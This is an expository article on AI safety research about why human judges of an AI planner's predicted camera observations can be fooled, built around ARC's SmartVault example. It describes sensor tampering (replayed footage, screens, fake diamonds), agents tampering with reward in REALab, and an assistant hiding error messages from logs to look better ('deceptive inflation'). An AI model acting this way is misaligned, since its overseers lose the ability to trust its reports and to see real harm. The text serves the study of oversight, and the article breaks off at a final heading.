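# Judging an AI's predicted observations when its actions are too complex to check

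## The predictor, the planner and the human judge

An AI system can plan by using a learned model to predict the results of many possible courses of action, then carrying out the one with the best predicted result. If the predictions are camera images or other sensor readings, people can rate them even when the actions are too long or too strange for anyone to follow. People then judge only whether an outcome looks right, which they are fairly good at, and the system works out how to achieve it. The weakness is that people are rating a forecast of what sensors will record, and sensors record only part of what happens.

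The usual example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, whose only purpose is to protect a diamond from thieves. The building has many sensors and actuators (such as locks and motors), and the right combination of them can stop even a very sophisticated robbery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

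### How the SmartVault chooses its actions

The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's past observations and a candidate *action sequence* (the full list of steps in a plan) and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries out that sequence. The owner can follow some sequences from start to finish, but many are too complex. For those, the owner watches the predicted video and rates it good if the diamond is on its pedestal and bad if the pedestal is empty.

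Nobody could rate a video for every sequence the system might try. ARC's design therefore trains a further model on a sample of human ratings, so that it can rate new videos the way a person would. The *judge*, in what follows, is either the human or this stand-in. A *planner* then searches over action sequences for the one whose predicted video the judge rates highest. With $a$ for an action sequence, $o_{\text{past}}$ and $o_{\text{future}}$ for what the camera has shown and will show, and $R$ for the rating, the vault carries out

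$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(o_{\text{future}}) \mid o_{\text{past}}, a\,\big].$$

The actions enter this formula only through the predictor. The rating depends only on the video, so a sequence of actions that destroys a neighboring building loses no points unless the video shows the damage.

Christiano and colleagues make two simplifications. Their vault commits to all its actions at once, whereas a real one would act, observe and plan again. They also describe the planner as a brute-force search, whereas a real planner would use learned shortcuts to decide which action sequences to consider. Those shortcuts would be learned models with the same problem, but they do not think this changes the basic picture.

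*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier version of the judge's role. In its method, a learned model generates stretches of behaviour, a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, a reward model is fitted to the labels, and a planner optimises that reward. The user can therefore label dangerous situations without anyone having to enter them. In a simple navigation task, the reward model identified every unsafe state and the resulting agent never visited one, while agents from the comparison methods failed 75% of the time. However, the users in these experiments were simulated, and the method assumes that the user knows which states are unsafe, so the results are little evidence of whether a person would interpret a generated scene correctly. The method also needs a penalty on unlikely behaviour, because without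 one the generated scenes can become incomprehensible to the person labelling them.

### Why an action sequence can resist checking

The owner of the vault might prefer to read the plan itself, but one obstacle is its length. The robot policies that Google DeepMind tests issue 50 commands a second, so eight seconds of work on a table top takes 400 commands, and a vault that ran at the same rate for a year would issue about 1.6 billion. Each command may be intelligible, so a larger staff of readers would help.

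Adding more readers doesn't help when a plan relies on a mechanism that none of them knows. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, gives the example of someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. A proposal to run cold river water over the surfaces of a room would make sense to this person, but a sketch of an air conditioner would not, unless somebody explained it or switched the machine on. Even if the sketch were short and complete, the person would lack the physics that connects it to a cold room. The case for judging results instead of methods is that the same person could step into the cooled room and immediately tell that it is cold.

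A few familiar steps can also combine to do something that no single step reveals. Suppose one command sets a vault door to unlock whenever its power fails, as a fire regulation might require. Another moves the heating onto the same circuit as the door, and a third turns the heating up. Each is a normal piece of building management, but together they blow the fuse, which cuts power to the door and unlocks the vault. A reviewer who approves steps one at a time will approve all three. Checking combinations takes far more work, because 400 commands contain 79,800 pairs, even without counting triples or the order of the steps.

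Developers could refuse to build systems that select plans nobody understands. Christiano and colleagues mention this option but worry that the refusal will not last, because if such planning turns out to be very effective, somebody will have a strong incentive to use it.

### Where the arrangement exists today

Robotics has come closest to building the SmartVault. Researchers there call the predictor a *world model*. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a model that predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve, given a history of interaction and, optionally, a candidate sequence of actions. The survey traces these models back to Deep Visual Foresight, a system that predicted future pixels from a robot's actions and used the predictions to choose among them. Many later systems predict compressed internal states and never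 produce a picture. A human judge needs the picture, so systems that generate images matter most here.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), adapts a commercial-grade video generator to predict the images that should follow from four cameras' current images and a sequence of robot poses. Human evaluators watch the eight-second predicted video and mark it as a success or a failure. Ranking competing robot policies by these marks gives roughly the right order. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a loop that makes longer predictions possible without a real robot. The robot's policy chooses actions from a predicted image, the world model predicts the images that follow, and the policy chooses again.

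In these two cases people use the predictions to compare policies, and no planner searches for the plan with the best-looking video. *Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford University, adds the search. Its model proposes several short action sequences, generates the camera images that each should produce, estimates how likely each predicted situation is to end in success, and has the robot carry out the sequence with the highest estimate. The system ran on real two-armed robots. The estimate, learned from the recorded outcomes of earlier attempts, replaces the human judge, so no person looks at the predicted images before the robot moves.

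Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested other judges in the same loop, including a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Apart from Cosmos Policy's own estimate, every judge worked from the predicted images, sometimes with the current image or the task instruction added. None was given the actions or the real outcome of the attempt. The SmartVault's owner is in the same position, although the worst outcome in these tests was a misplaced mug. The judges missed most of the improvement that a better choice among the same candidates would have brought.

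The actions of language-model agents, which write and run code or operate other software over many steps, can also be too complex for people to check. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the conduct of a group of OpenAI agents. Two of the three were staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the other was from Redwood Research. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files over a few days, as well as about 1,300 transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens each, and had to leave most of the reading to other AI agents. Language-model agents do not usually come with a separate predictor that shows what each plan would lead to, but as with the SmartVault, a reviewer who cannot get through the record of actions will tend to judge by the visible result.

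### Unseen variables and unfamiliar cases

To say exactly what a predicted video leaves out, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works like a *Bayes net*. This is a diagram of variables in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. Every variable comes with a table that gives the probability of its values for each setting of the variables that point to it, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of a complete state of affairs:

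$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_i P\big(x_i \mid \text{parents}(x_i)\big).$$

Four variables are enough for a small SmartVault. Let $A$ be the action sequence, $D$ whether the diamond is on its pedestal at the end, $S$ whether a screen with a picture of the diamond stands in front of the lens, and $V$ whether the video shows a diamond. The screen is the standard illustration: a thief takes the diamond and puts up the screen on the way out. $A$ and $V$ are in front of the judge, although $A$ may be unreadable. $D$ and $S$ are *unseen variables*. The predictor has to take them into account to get the video right, and it obtains the probability of the video by summing over them:

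$$P(V \mid A)=\sum_{D,\,S} P(D \mid A)\,P(S \mid A, D)\,P(V \mid D, S).$$

That sum can lose important information, as an invented example shows. Suppose that under a plain sequence that locks the doors, the diamond stays put with probability 0.99, and a thief who gets it puts up a screen 5% of the time. The camera will show a diamond with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 99%. Suppose that under a complicated sequence, the diamond stays put with probability 0.20, and a successful thief puts up a screen 95% of the time. The camera will show a diamond with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95, or 96%. The two sequences look almost equally good to the judge, because the video doesn't show the predictor's probabilities that the diamond stays put, which are 99% and 20%.

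The judge also has to infer from the video whether the diamond is really there. Someone who has only seen ordinary nights will apply the ordinary-night figures to both videos and conclude that a visible diamond is real with a probability above 99.9%. For the complicated sequence, the correct probability, on the predictor's figures, is 0.20 / 0.96, or about 21%. The model uses these figures to make its prediction, but the predicted observations do not show them. Information of this kind is called the model's *latent knowledge*. ARC proposes training an added part of the model, a *reporter*, to answer questions about this knowledge.

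Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) explain in *Conditioning Predictive Models* why an accurate predictor must model things that its observations never show. It must model both the world and the camera through which it observes the world, since almost anything in the world could later affect the camera. For example, the wall behind the camera is never in the picture, but a predictor that ignored the wall would go wrong if somebody drilled through it.

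Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no trained network is literally a Bayes net. They expect a real predictor to be a mess of shortcuts and correlations that includes something like this kind of inference. They use the net as a test case because they think a remedy that fails in such a tidy case is unlikely to do better in an untidy one. That seems fair for ruling remedies out, but a given network may not contain anything that corresponds to "the diamond is on its pedestal" as neatly as the variable $D$ does.

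All of this assumes that the predictor's figures are right, which they may not be. *Distribution shift* is the difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases people later apply it to. A SmartVault predictor might learn from a few thousand quiet nights and some clumsy burglaries. The planner then uses it to predict the results of action sequences that nobody has run. Because the planner picks the sequence with the highest rating, its search is likely to find any errors in the predictor that raise the rating. The model that stands in for the human judge has the same weakness, since it must rate videos unlike any that people rated to train it.

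*Cosmos Policy* first trained its model on demonstrations, nearly all of them successful, and found that this was not enough for planning, because the model had seen too narrow a range of situations and actions to predict well outside it. It then also trained the model on the robot's own attempts, including failures. Christiano and colleagues expect something similar for the vault, with several rounds of training on increasingly sophisticated plans. On the judging side, Reddy and colleagues generated the behaviour that their reward model rated highest and showed it to the user, who could correct ratings that were too high before the agent acted on them.

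### Accuracy and meaning

Anyone who rates a predicted video of the diamond therefore has to judge two things. The first is whether the camera will record these images if the vault carries out this sequence. The second is whether the diamond will be in the vault if the camera does record them. Hubinger and colleagues make the same distinction, between whether the camera shows a diamond and whether there is a diamond in the vault, and point out that a predictor of camera images gives direct access only to what the camera shows.

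If a sequence of actions is safe to try, a straightforward way to test the predictor's accuracy is to run the sequence and compare the recording with the prediction. A predictor that passed this test on earlier sequences may still fail on later ones, mainly because of distribution shift.

The same comparison cannot show whether the diamond is there. In the example with the screen, the complicated sequence produces the predicted picture in 96 of 100 runs and loses the diamond in 80. In 76 runs it does both, so the recording matches the prediction while the pedestal is empty. Sensor tampering, which is any action that makes the sensors show a good outcome whether or not it has happened, therefore passes a test of accuracy. Training the predictor on more footage could bring its 96% estimate closer to the true frequency, but the judge still couldn't tell from the picture whether the diamond was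 there.

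## Checking that the predicted observations are accurate

A tester can compare recordings with predictions without understanding the AI's actions. If the predictor fails this test, the judge has no reason to look at its videos.

### Scoring rules and calibration

Comparing videos frame by frame would mostly measure details that nobody cares about. A simpler test asks a yes-or-no question about each recording, such as whether the camera shows a diamond at dawn, and scores the probability that the predictor gave to "yes". The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome. With $p_i$ for the forecast probability in run $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it doesn't, the score over $N$ runs is

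$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. Suppose the predictor gives 90% in each of 100 runs and the diamond appears in 70 of them. Those 70 runs contribute 0.01 each and the other 30 contribute 0.81 each, so the score, which is their average, is 0.25. A forecast of 70% every time would have scored 0.21, the best possible for a constant forecast. If an event has probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$, which is lowest when $p=q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The absolute difference $|p-y|$ is not proper, because for an event with a 70% chance it gives the best expected score to a forecast of 100%.

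A predictor is *calibrated* if events it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone doesn't make a predictor useful for choosing plans. Suppose the diamond appears in 50 of 100 runs. A predictor that gives 50% every time is calibrated and scores 0.25, but a planner can't use it to choose between plans. Another predictor gives 90% to 50 of the runs, and the diamond appears in 45 of them. It gives 10% to the other 50, and the diamond appears in 5 of them. This predictor is also calibrated, and it scores 0.09.

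Both measures are averages over the test runs. If the tester picked those runs at random, the averages describe the predictor's accuracy on a typical plan, but a planner looks for an exceptional one.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans that are all worth exactly 0. The predictor's estimate for each plan is the true value plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A tester who ran a random sample of these plans would find no bias, because the estimates are too high as often as they are too low. The planner, however, takes the plan with the highest estimate. For $n$ plans, the expected value of that estimate is

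$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat v_i\big]=\int v\; n\,F(v)^{n-1} f(v)\,dv,$$

where $f$ is the normal density and $F$ its cumulative distribution. For $n=1{,}000$ this comes to about 3.2. The chosen plan is still worth 0, so the whole 3.2 is error. Any one plan has only about a 1 in 740 chance of an estimate above 3, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 gets there is about 74%.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment on average, even when no single estimate is biased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the proof, which compares the chosen plan with the plan that is truly best. The chosen plan has at least as high an estimate and at most as high a true value, so it is overestimated by at least as much as the best plan. Since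 the best plan's overestimate averages zero, the chosen plan's must average zero or more. The expected disappointment grows as more options are considered. Smith and Winkler put it at 1.54 standard deviations for ten equal options, and it would be about 4.9 for a million.

The worst case is when all the plans are equally good. If some are much better than others, the best-looking plan is more often a good one. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, report that with three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. Errors that all plans share also do less harm, because a predictor that overrates every plan by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

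Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis, and moving it further when the estimate is noisier. In the example, this would bring all 1,000 estimates back to 0, which is correct. But Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions needed for this adjustment would come from. That is hard to answer for a planner that proposes unfamiliar plans, because test runs only show how large the errors were on plans that somebody has already tried.

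### Model exploitation

The errors in that example were random, and the planner found the largest by chance. A learned predictor also makes systematic errors, and a planner that repeatedly refines its plans can move steadily towards them. Researchers in *model-based reinforcement learning*, where a system learns a predictor and uses it to work out how to earn reward, call this *model exploitation*. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the resulting behaviour can do much worse in the real environment than the model predicted.

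Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of search. In one simulated task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In each round, the planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, and fits a distribution to them, from which it samples the next 300. The plan reached the goal in 56% of the 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

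Tian and colleagues traced the errors to the training data, where the stored positions recorded only half the movement visible in the images. Further training on corrected positions raised the success rate after 30 rounds to 82%. The predictor's average error on held-out data looked normal, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault that planning exposed. In nearly every failing plan on this task, the predicted final image looked as much like the training data as a real image did, so a judge would have seen a realistic picture of success.

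How often this happens depends on the task. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of predictor, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in its search. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) had found planning by repeated sampling fairly robust. The sampling planner hardly exploited the model, while a planner that adjusted its actions step by step in whichever direction improved the prediction exploited it badly. The two results are compatible, because that comparison used a maze task on which Tian and colleagues also found that the final plan never failed on a problem solved during the search, but results on the maze are a poor guide to other tasks.

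A tester should therefore use plans that the planner itself produces, with the amount of search it will use in practice. Tian and colleagues suggest starting with about 50 problems. The result applies only to that planner and that amount of search, so anyone who lets the planner search longer has to test again.

### Defences and their costs

*Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) names two standard responses to model error, using several predictors and keeping predictions short. Developers usually train a group of predictors, called an *ensemble*, on the same data from different random starting points. The predictors tend to agree on familiar plans and disagree on strange ones, so disagreement is a warning that the predictions may be wrong. The drawback is that every candidate plan needs several predictions. How the planner combines them also matters. *Towards Tractable Optimism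 in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a rule that always took the most favourable prediction relied most heavily on the least accurate models.

Planners usually turn disagreement into a penalty for uncertainty. If $\bar R(a)$ is the average rating that action sequence $a$ receives across the predictors and $s(a)$ is the spread of those ratings, the planner maximises

$$\bar R(a)-\lambda\, s(a),$$

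where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, a plan with an average of 0.95 and a spread of 0.20 scores 0.75 and loses to a plan that every predictor rates at 0.90. On the door task, a penalty on disagreement among five predictors raised success from 39% to 61%. Predictors that learned from the same faulty data can share a mistake, though, and then their agreement means little. That may be why the penalty recovered only part of what the corrected data did.

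The penalty also counts against good plans that are unfamiliar. This is a serious drawback for the SmartVault's owner, because the search was meant to find defences no person would have thought of. A penalty strong enough to exclude every exploit might leave only plans the owner could have checked by reading.

Tian and colleagues propose a penalty that needs less computation and uses a single predictor. A small added network infers, from two successive predicted states, the total movement the agent must have made between them. If the inferred movement differs from the planned one, the plan loses points. Success on the door task rose to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. The method assumes that actions can be inferred from the predicted states, which is plausible for a moving agent but much less so for a building full of locks and motors. It also did not significantly help planners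 that rarely exploited their predictor, and their success fell on some tasks.

Short plans help because small errors build up. If each step of a prediction is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a ten-step prediction is entirely right about 90% of the time and a hundred-step prediction about 37%. In *model predictive control*, the planner plans a sequence of actions, carries out only the first part, looks at the real result and plans again. On the door task, with each search stopped after ten rounds, the first plan succeeded in 54% of problems. Allowing a second plan from wherever the agent had ended up raised this to 88%. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also attributes the small gap between predicted and actual reward on one of its tasks to short predictions and constant re-planning.

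A planner that predicts only eight seconds ahead may accept a plan that does damage a minute later. Frequent re-planning also gives the judge many more predictions to rate, so in practice a learned model has to do the rating. And re-planning only helps if the agent can recover from the first mistake.

Developers can also retrain the predictor on the planner's own failures. *Cosmos Policy* needed data of this kind, but Agrawal and colleagues found that adding executed plans to the training data did not improve their step-by-step planner. The planner improved when they trained the predictor on states and actions with small changes, chosen to make the predictor's error as large as possible. It then matched or beat the sampling planner in a tenth of the time.

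### Robot policies inside video models

Researchers who use video models to compare robot policies have run some of the largest tests of predicted observations against real ones. Google DeepMind ran more than 1,600 real trials for *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. The team first tested eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in the video model and on real robots. The predicted success rates put the policies in roughly the right order but were lower than the real ones. The team then tested the strongest policy with changes to the background, the objects to be handled or the clutter on the table. Predicted and real success across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

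*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a test closer to the SmartVault. Its predictor received only the first image and the full action sequence, and had to predict everything that followed. The test ran six policies in 90 matched sessions each, for 540 evaluations, and GPT-5 judged the predicted videos. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the predictor ranked the policies with almost no errors.

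These figures are encouraging, but a model can make large errors and still have a high correlation. A model that subtracted 20 percentage points from every policy's success rate would have a correlation of exactly 1. The correlation is also between averages, so a model can get a policy's success rate right while predicting the wrong failures. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven video models and found that agreement on success rates did not ensure accurate predictions of how or when a policy fails.

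Many models are also too optimistic. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both models it tested made tasks look easier than they were, though it used only five real trials per task and policy. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this optimism partly to training data that consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model may show an object rising with the gripper after the gripper has missed it. They altered recorded actions to produce 160 such test cases, and human annotators found implausible interactions in 48% of their model's videos. Further training with a learned judge of video defects cut this to 6%. The judge is given only the video, so it can penalise a floating object but not a plausible success that would not have happened in reality.

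Making an overly optimistic model more pessimistic doesn't necessarily make its predictions more accurate. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), labelling every altered action sequence as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded, reduced the optimism but left the model worse at telling successes from failures. Even with the better fix the paper proposes, using the model to pick the best of several candidate actions had no statistically established benefit.

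In the two studies with the highest agreement, nobody had selected the policies for looking good in the video model, as a SmartVault would. Their correlations describe how well a predictor ranks a handful of ordinary policies. A planner that searched thousands of action sequences for the best video would be far more likely to pick one that looks good because of a prediction error. Some optimisation against an imperfect model can still help. *HaWMPO* (2026) trained robot policies inside a video model while giving less weight to unreliable predictions, and average success on three sets of simulated tasks rose by 15 percentage points to 63.7%.

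### What test runs cannot cover

If a plan would do permanent damage when it goes wrong, testers can't run it just to score the prediction. They have to use similar but safer plans, and distribution shift may make the predictor less accurate on the dangerous one. They can sometimes stage a safe version of the dangerous plan, but not if it rewires a whole building. In one of Google DeepMind's predicted videos, a robot told to quickly grab a block touched a person's hand, and the team reproduced the behaviour with props.

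Checking predictions about rare events takes more runs than is practical. If a plan goes through $n$ independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing with that confidence that thieves succeed on fewer than one night in 10,000 would take about 30,000 nights without a theft, or 82 years. The Brier score also barely penalizes errors about rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 runs, a predictor that gives it probability 0 scores only one millionth worse, on average, than one that gives the correct probability.

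A prediction can also change what happens once people act on it. Suppose the predicted video shows a thief at three in the morning, so the owner hires a guard and the thief stays away. The recording contradicts the prediction, even though the prediction may have been right about a night without a guard. A prediction can also cause the event it describes, as when a forecast of queues outside a bank leads customers to withdraw their money. A tester can avoid both problems by keeping the predictions sealed until the runs are over, but this measures how accurate the predictions are when nobody reads them, and the SmartVault's owner reads them before every decision.

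## Why accurate predictions can still mislead the judge

Even a perfectly accurate predictor can lead the SmartVault's owner to choose a bad plan. Suppose one action sequence sends last week's footage to the owner's screen. The predictor correctly predicts that the screen will show a diamond all night. The judge rates the predicted video highly, so the planner selects that sequence. Every component has worked as its designers intended, but a thief could now take the diamond without changing the picture.

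The system can mislead the owner without any intent to deceive, because the planner only compares ratings. A sequence of actions can even tamper by accident. For example, a power surge that jams a door might also freeze the camera on a frame that shows the diamond.

More accurate predictions can mislead the judge more. A predictor trained without examples of frozen cameras may predict that the video will show an empty pedestal after a theft, so an action sequence that freezes the camera gets too low a rating. Further training corrects the prediction, which raises the sequence's rating even though the theft still happens.

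### Ways to fake the scene

A plan can interfere with the image of the diamond at any stage on its way to the owner. The vault's computer can replace the live images with a recording, or run software that draws a diamond into images of an empty pedestal. A motor can turn the camera towards an identical room. A thief can put a screen in front of the lens.

The plan can also involve staging the scene without touching the equipment. Christiano and colleagues give the example of replacing the real diamond with a fake. An engineer who inspected the camera and its cable would find nothing wrong. This still counts as sensor tampering, because the camera shows a diamond on the pedestal whether or not the real one is safe.

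A genuine video can also mislead the owner, if the harm happens out of the camera's view or after the last frame.

Because the owner rates the predicted video before the vault acts, a plan gains less from influencing the owner directly. For example, planning to bribe the owner the next day doesn't improve the plan's rating. But a plan can still get a better rating through what the video shows, such as a forged certificate next to a glass diamond.

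### A search over 100,000 plans

In the earlier example with the screen, the plain sequence had the higher rating, by 99% to 96%. A large search can reverse that order. Suppose the planner considers 100,000 plans. Of these, 200 protect the diamond, and each has a 95% chance of ending with a good video. Another 10 tamper with the camera, and each has a 99.9% chance. The other 99,790 plans do neither and have much lower chances.

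If the owner picked one of the 210 good-looking plans at random, the chance of picking a tampering plan would be 10/210, or 4.8%. The planner instead picks the highest-rated plan. All ten tampering plans rate above all 200 protecting plans, so it picks a tampering plan every time.

The chance of choosing a tampering plan therefore depends on how many plans the planner searches. Suppose it tries only a random sample of the 100,000 plans and takes the best one it finds. It will choose a tampering plan whenever the sample contains one.

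| Plans tried | Chance of finding a protecting plan | Chance of selecting a tampering plan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With 1,000 plans, the owner usually gets real protection, with a moderate risk of tampering. With 10,000 plans, the search almost certainly finds a plan that protects, but the planner usually selects one that tampers instead.

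The example assumes that the predictor's figures are right, that the rating depends only on the chance of a good video, and that all the protecting plans are equally reliable. The last assumption matters most. A single protecting plan with a 0.9995 chance of a good video would be rated above every tampering plan, even if the other 199 stayed at 0.95. The planner would also never choose a tampering plan if thieves often knocked the screen over, reducing those plans' chance of a good video to 0.94. If the judge gave the same rating to every plan above 0.9, the planner would choose among the 210 at random, and the risk would return to 4.8%. Errors in the predictions could also change the ranking in favor of either kind of plan.

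There is reason to expect tampering plans near the top of the ratings when the real task is hard. A plan that protects the diamond gets a good video by stopping the thieves, so its rating falls as thieves become more skilled. A plan that plays a recording gets the same video whatever the thieves do, so its rating depends only on how well the trick works. On a quiet street, ordinary locks might protect the diamond on 9,999 nights out of 10,000, and interfering with the camera would only add a way for something to go wrong. But the owner of a SmartVault wants a complicated search because ordinary locks are not enough.

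### Earlier versions of the problem

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an early version of this problem in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined an agent with a *delusion box*, a device that lets it replace its own observations with any others. An agent that maximises the reward it observes has a reason to use the box, since the box can show it the highest possible reward. So does an agent that relies on its observations to tell whether it has reached a goal. An agent that seeks knowledge has no such reason, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. In the SmartVault, the owner sees the false picture, while the predictor's internal state may still represent what happened to the diamond.

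Paul Christiano's 2016 *informed oversight problem* is closer to the owner's position. The problem is how an overseer can reward a system correctly when the system knows things about its own actions that the overseer does not. A system that earns rewards for original stories could copy one from a book that its overseer has never read. An overseer with better judgement about stories would still reward the copy, because they would not know about the book.

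Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated world in which agents can tamper with their own feedback. In an ordinary simulation, the agent cannot interfere with the channel that delivers its reward. In REALab, the reward is stored as the difference in position between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry away. The intended task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor.

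On this task, an agent that learned from immediate rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, although it scored somewhat lower than the demonstrator. A third agent received advice, also through blocks, on the value of each possible action, and always chose the action with the highest value at that moment. It collected apples until it happened to be next to a block, then picked it up.

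The possibility of tampering was therefore not enough to produce it. Kumar and colleagues list conditions that make tampering more likely, including a more capable agent, actions that each have large effects, feedback equipment that the agent has to handle as part of its task, and tampering whose effects are large and lasting. The SmartVault meets most of these conditions. It has a powerful planner and controls the building that contains its camera, and a frozen image can last all night.

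One safeguard they discuss, training an agent only on data collected beforehand, would help the SmartVault less. Such an agent has little opportunity to tamper while it is learning, but a planner with a good predictor can find a tampering sequence even if the vault has never carried one out.

Kumar and colleagues also show why an owner might not discover the tampering. They imagine an AI that runs a trading firm and alters the function that calculates the firm's profits. The firm could check the figures by selling all its assets, but that is too expensive to do regularly, so it might lose a lot of money before discovering the tampering.

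### Judges who see only part of the environment

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out mathematically what happens in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* when people can only partly see the behaviour they rate. Earlier analyses had assumed that people see everything relevant. In this method, a common way to train language models, people compare examples of a system's behaviour, developers fit a reward model to their choices, and the system learns to maximise the modelled reward.

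In their model, a sequence of states $s$ has a true value $G(s)$, but the judge sees only observations $o$. The judge has a belief $B(s\mid o)$ about how likely each sequence is, given those observations, and values the observations at the average

$$\hat G(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s).$$

When the judge compares $o$ with $o'$, the probability of preferring $o$ is

$$P(o\succ o')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\hat G(o)-\hat G(o'))}},$$

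where a larger $\beta$ means that the judge more reliably picks the option that looks better. This is a generous model of a person, since the only systematic mistakes come from the judge's beliefs about what the observations leave out.

Standard training on these choices favours the *policy*, or way of choosing actions, with the highest apparent value. Call a policy's true average value $J$ and its apparent average value $J_{\text{obs}}$. The two are equal if the judge knows exactly which policy produced the observations, understands how the environment works and reasons perfectly. The SmartVault's owner can't know exactly which policy was used when the action sequence is unreadable.

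Lang and colleagues split the judge's errors into average overestimation, $E^+$, and average underestimation, $E^-$, so that

$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-.$$

Suppose the policy that looks best is not actually the best, and the best policy does not look best. Then the policy that looks best has a lower $J$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the best policy. Its $E^+-E^-$ must therefore be higher, so it has more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

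They call the first failure *deceptive inflation*: a policy looks better partly because the judge overestimates it more. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the judge reads. To see how hiding errors can win, suppose, with invented figures, that installation succeeds half the time and success is worth 6. A failure with a visible error is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −5, and not trying is worth 0. If the log has no message about the installation, the judge assigns probability $p$ to a hidden failure and $1-p$ to the assistant not having tried.

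An assistant that reports errors has an average value of 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1, and the judge sees this correctly. An assistant that hides errors appears to be worth

$$0.5\times 6+0.5\times(-5p)=3-2.5p.$$

This is more than 1 whenever $p$ is below 0.8, so even a judge who thinks hidden errors are more likely than not may reward hiding them. The true average value of hiding errors is only 0.5.

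The second failure is *overjustification*, in which a policy gives up real value to stop the judge underestimating it. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so a suspicious judge may assume the assistant never attempted it. The assistant then learns to produce long, detailed logs that the judge would rather not read. More openness can therefore leave the judge worse off, although for the vault deceptive inflation is the greater danger.

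The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It shows that at least one of the two failures occurs when the policy that looks best is not among the best, but it does not show how large the loss will be.

Lang and colleagues show that developers may be unable to correct for what the judge can't see, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the judge's beliefs. Suppose an owner sees a picture of a diamond on the pedestal and thinks it is real with probability 0.999. If the owner values a real diamond at 1 and a fake at 0, the picture is worth 0.999. A second owner, who doesn't care whether the diamond is real and values either kind at 0.999, would rate the picture the same. Developers couldn't tell the two owners apart from any number of ratings of this picture.

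They call what the comparisons leave undetermined the *ambiguity*. Let $\mathbf B$ be the table of the judge's beliefs and $\Gamma$ the operation that adds up rewards for individual states to give the value of a whole sequence. The ambiguity is then

$$\ker \mathbf B\cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma.$$

The judge's comparisons can't detect a change to the value function that averages out to zero under the judge's beliefs for every possible observation. Such a change matters only if some set of rewards could produce it. If the only change that meets both conditions is zero, the comparisons determine the true values up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. In that case, small errors in the developers' account of the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the values they infer.

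Small experiments with a simulated judge matched much of this analysis. In four settings, standard training never found the best policy, while a method that used the judge's exact beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain in that setting. The method also needs a full description of what the judge believes after every possible observation, which nobody has for a real person watching a building.

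### When a test score is the sensor

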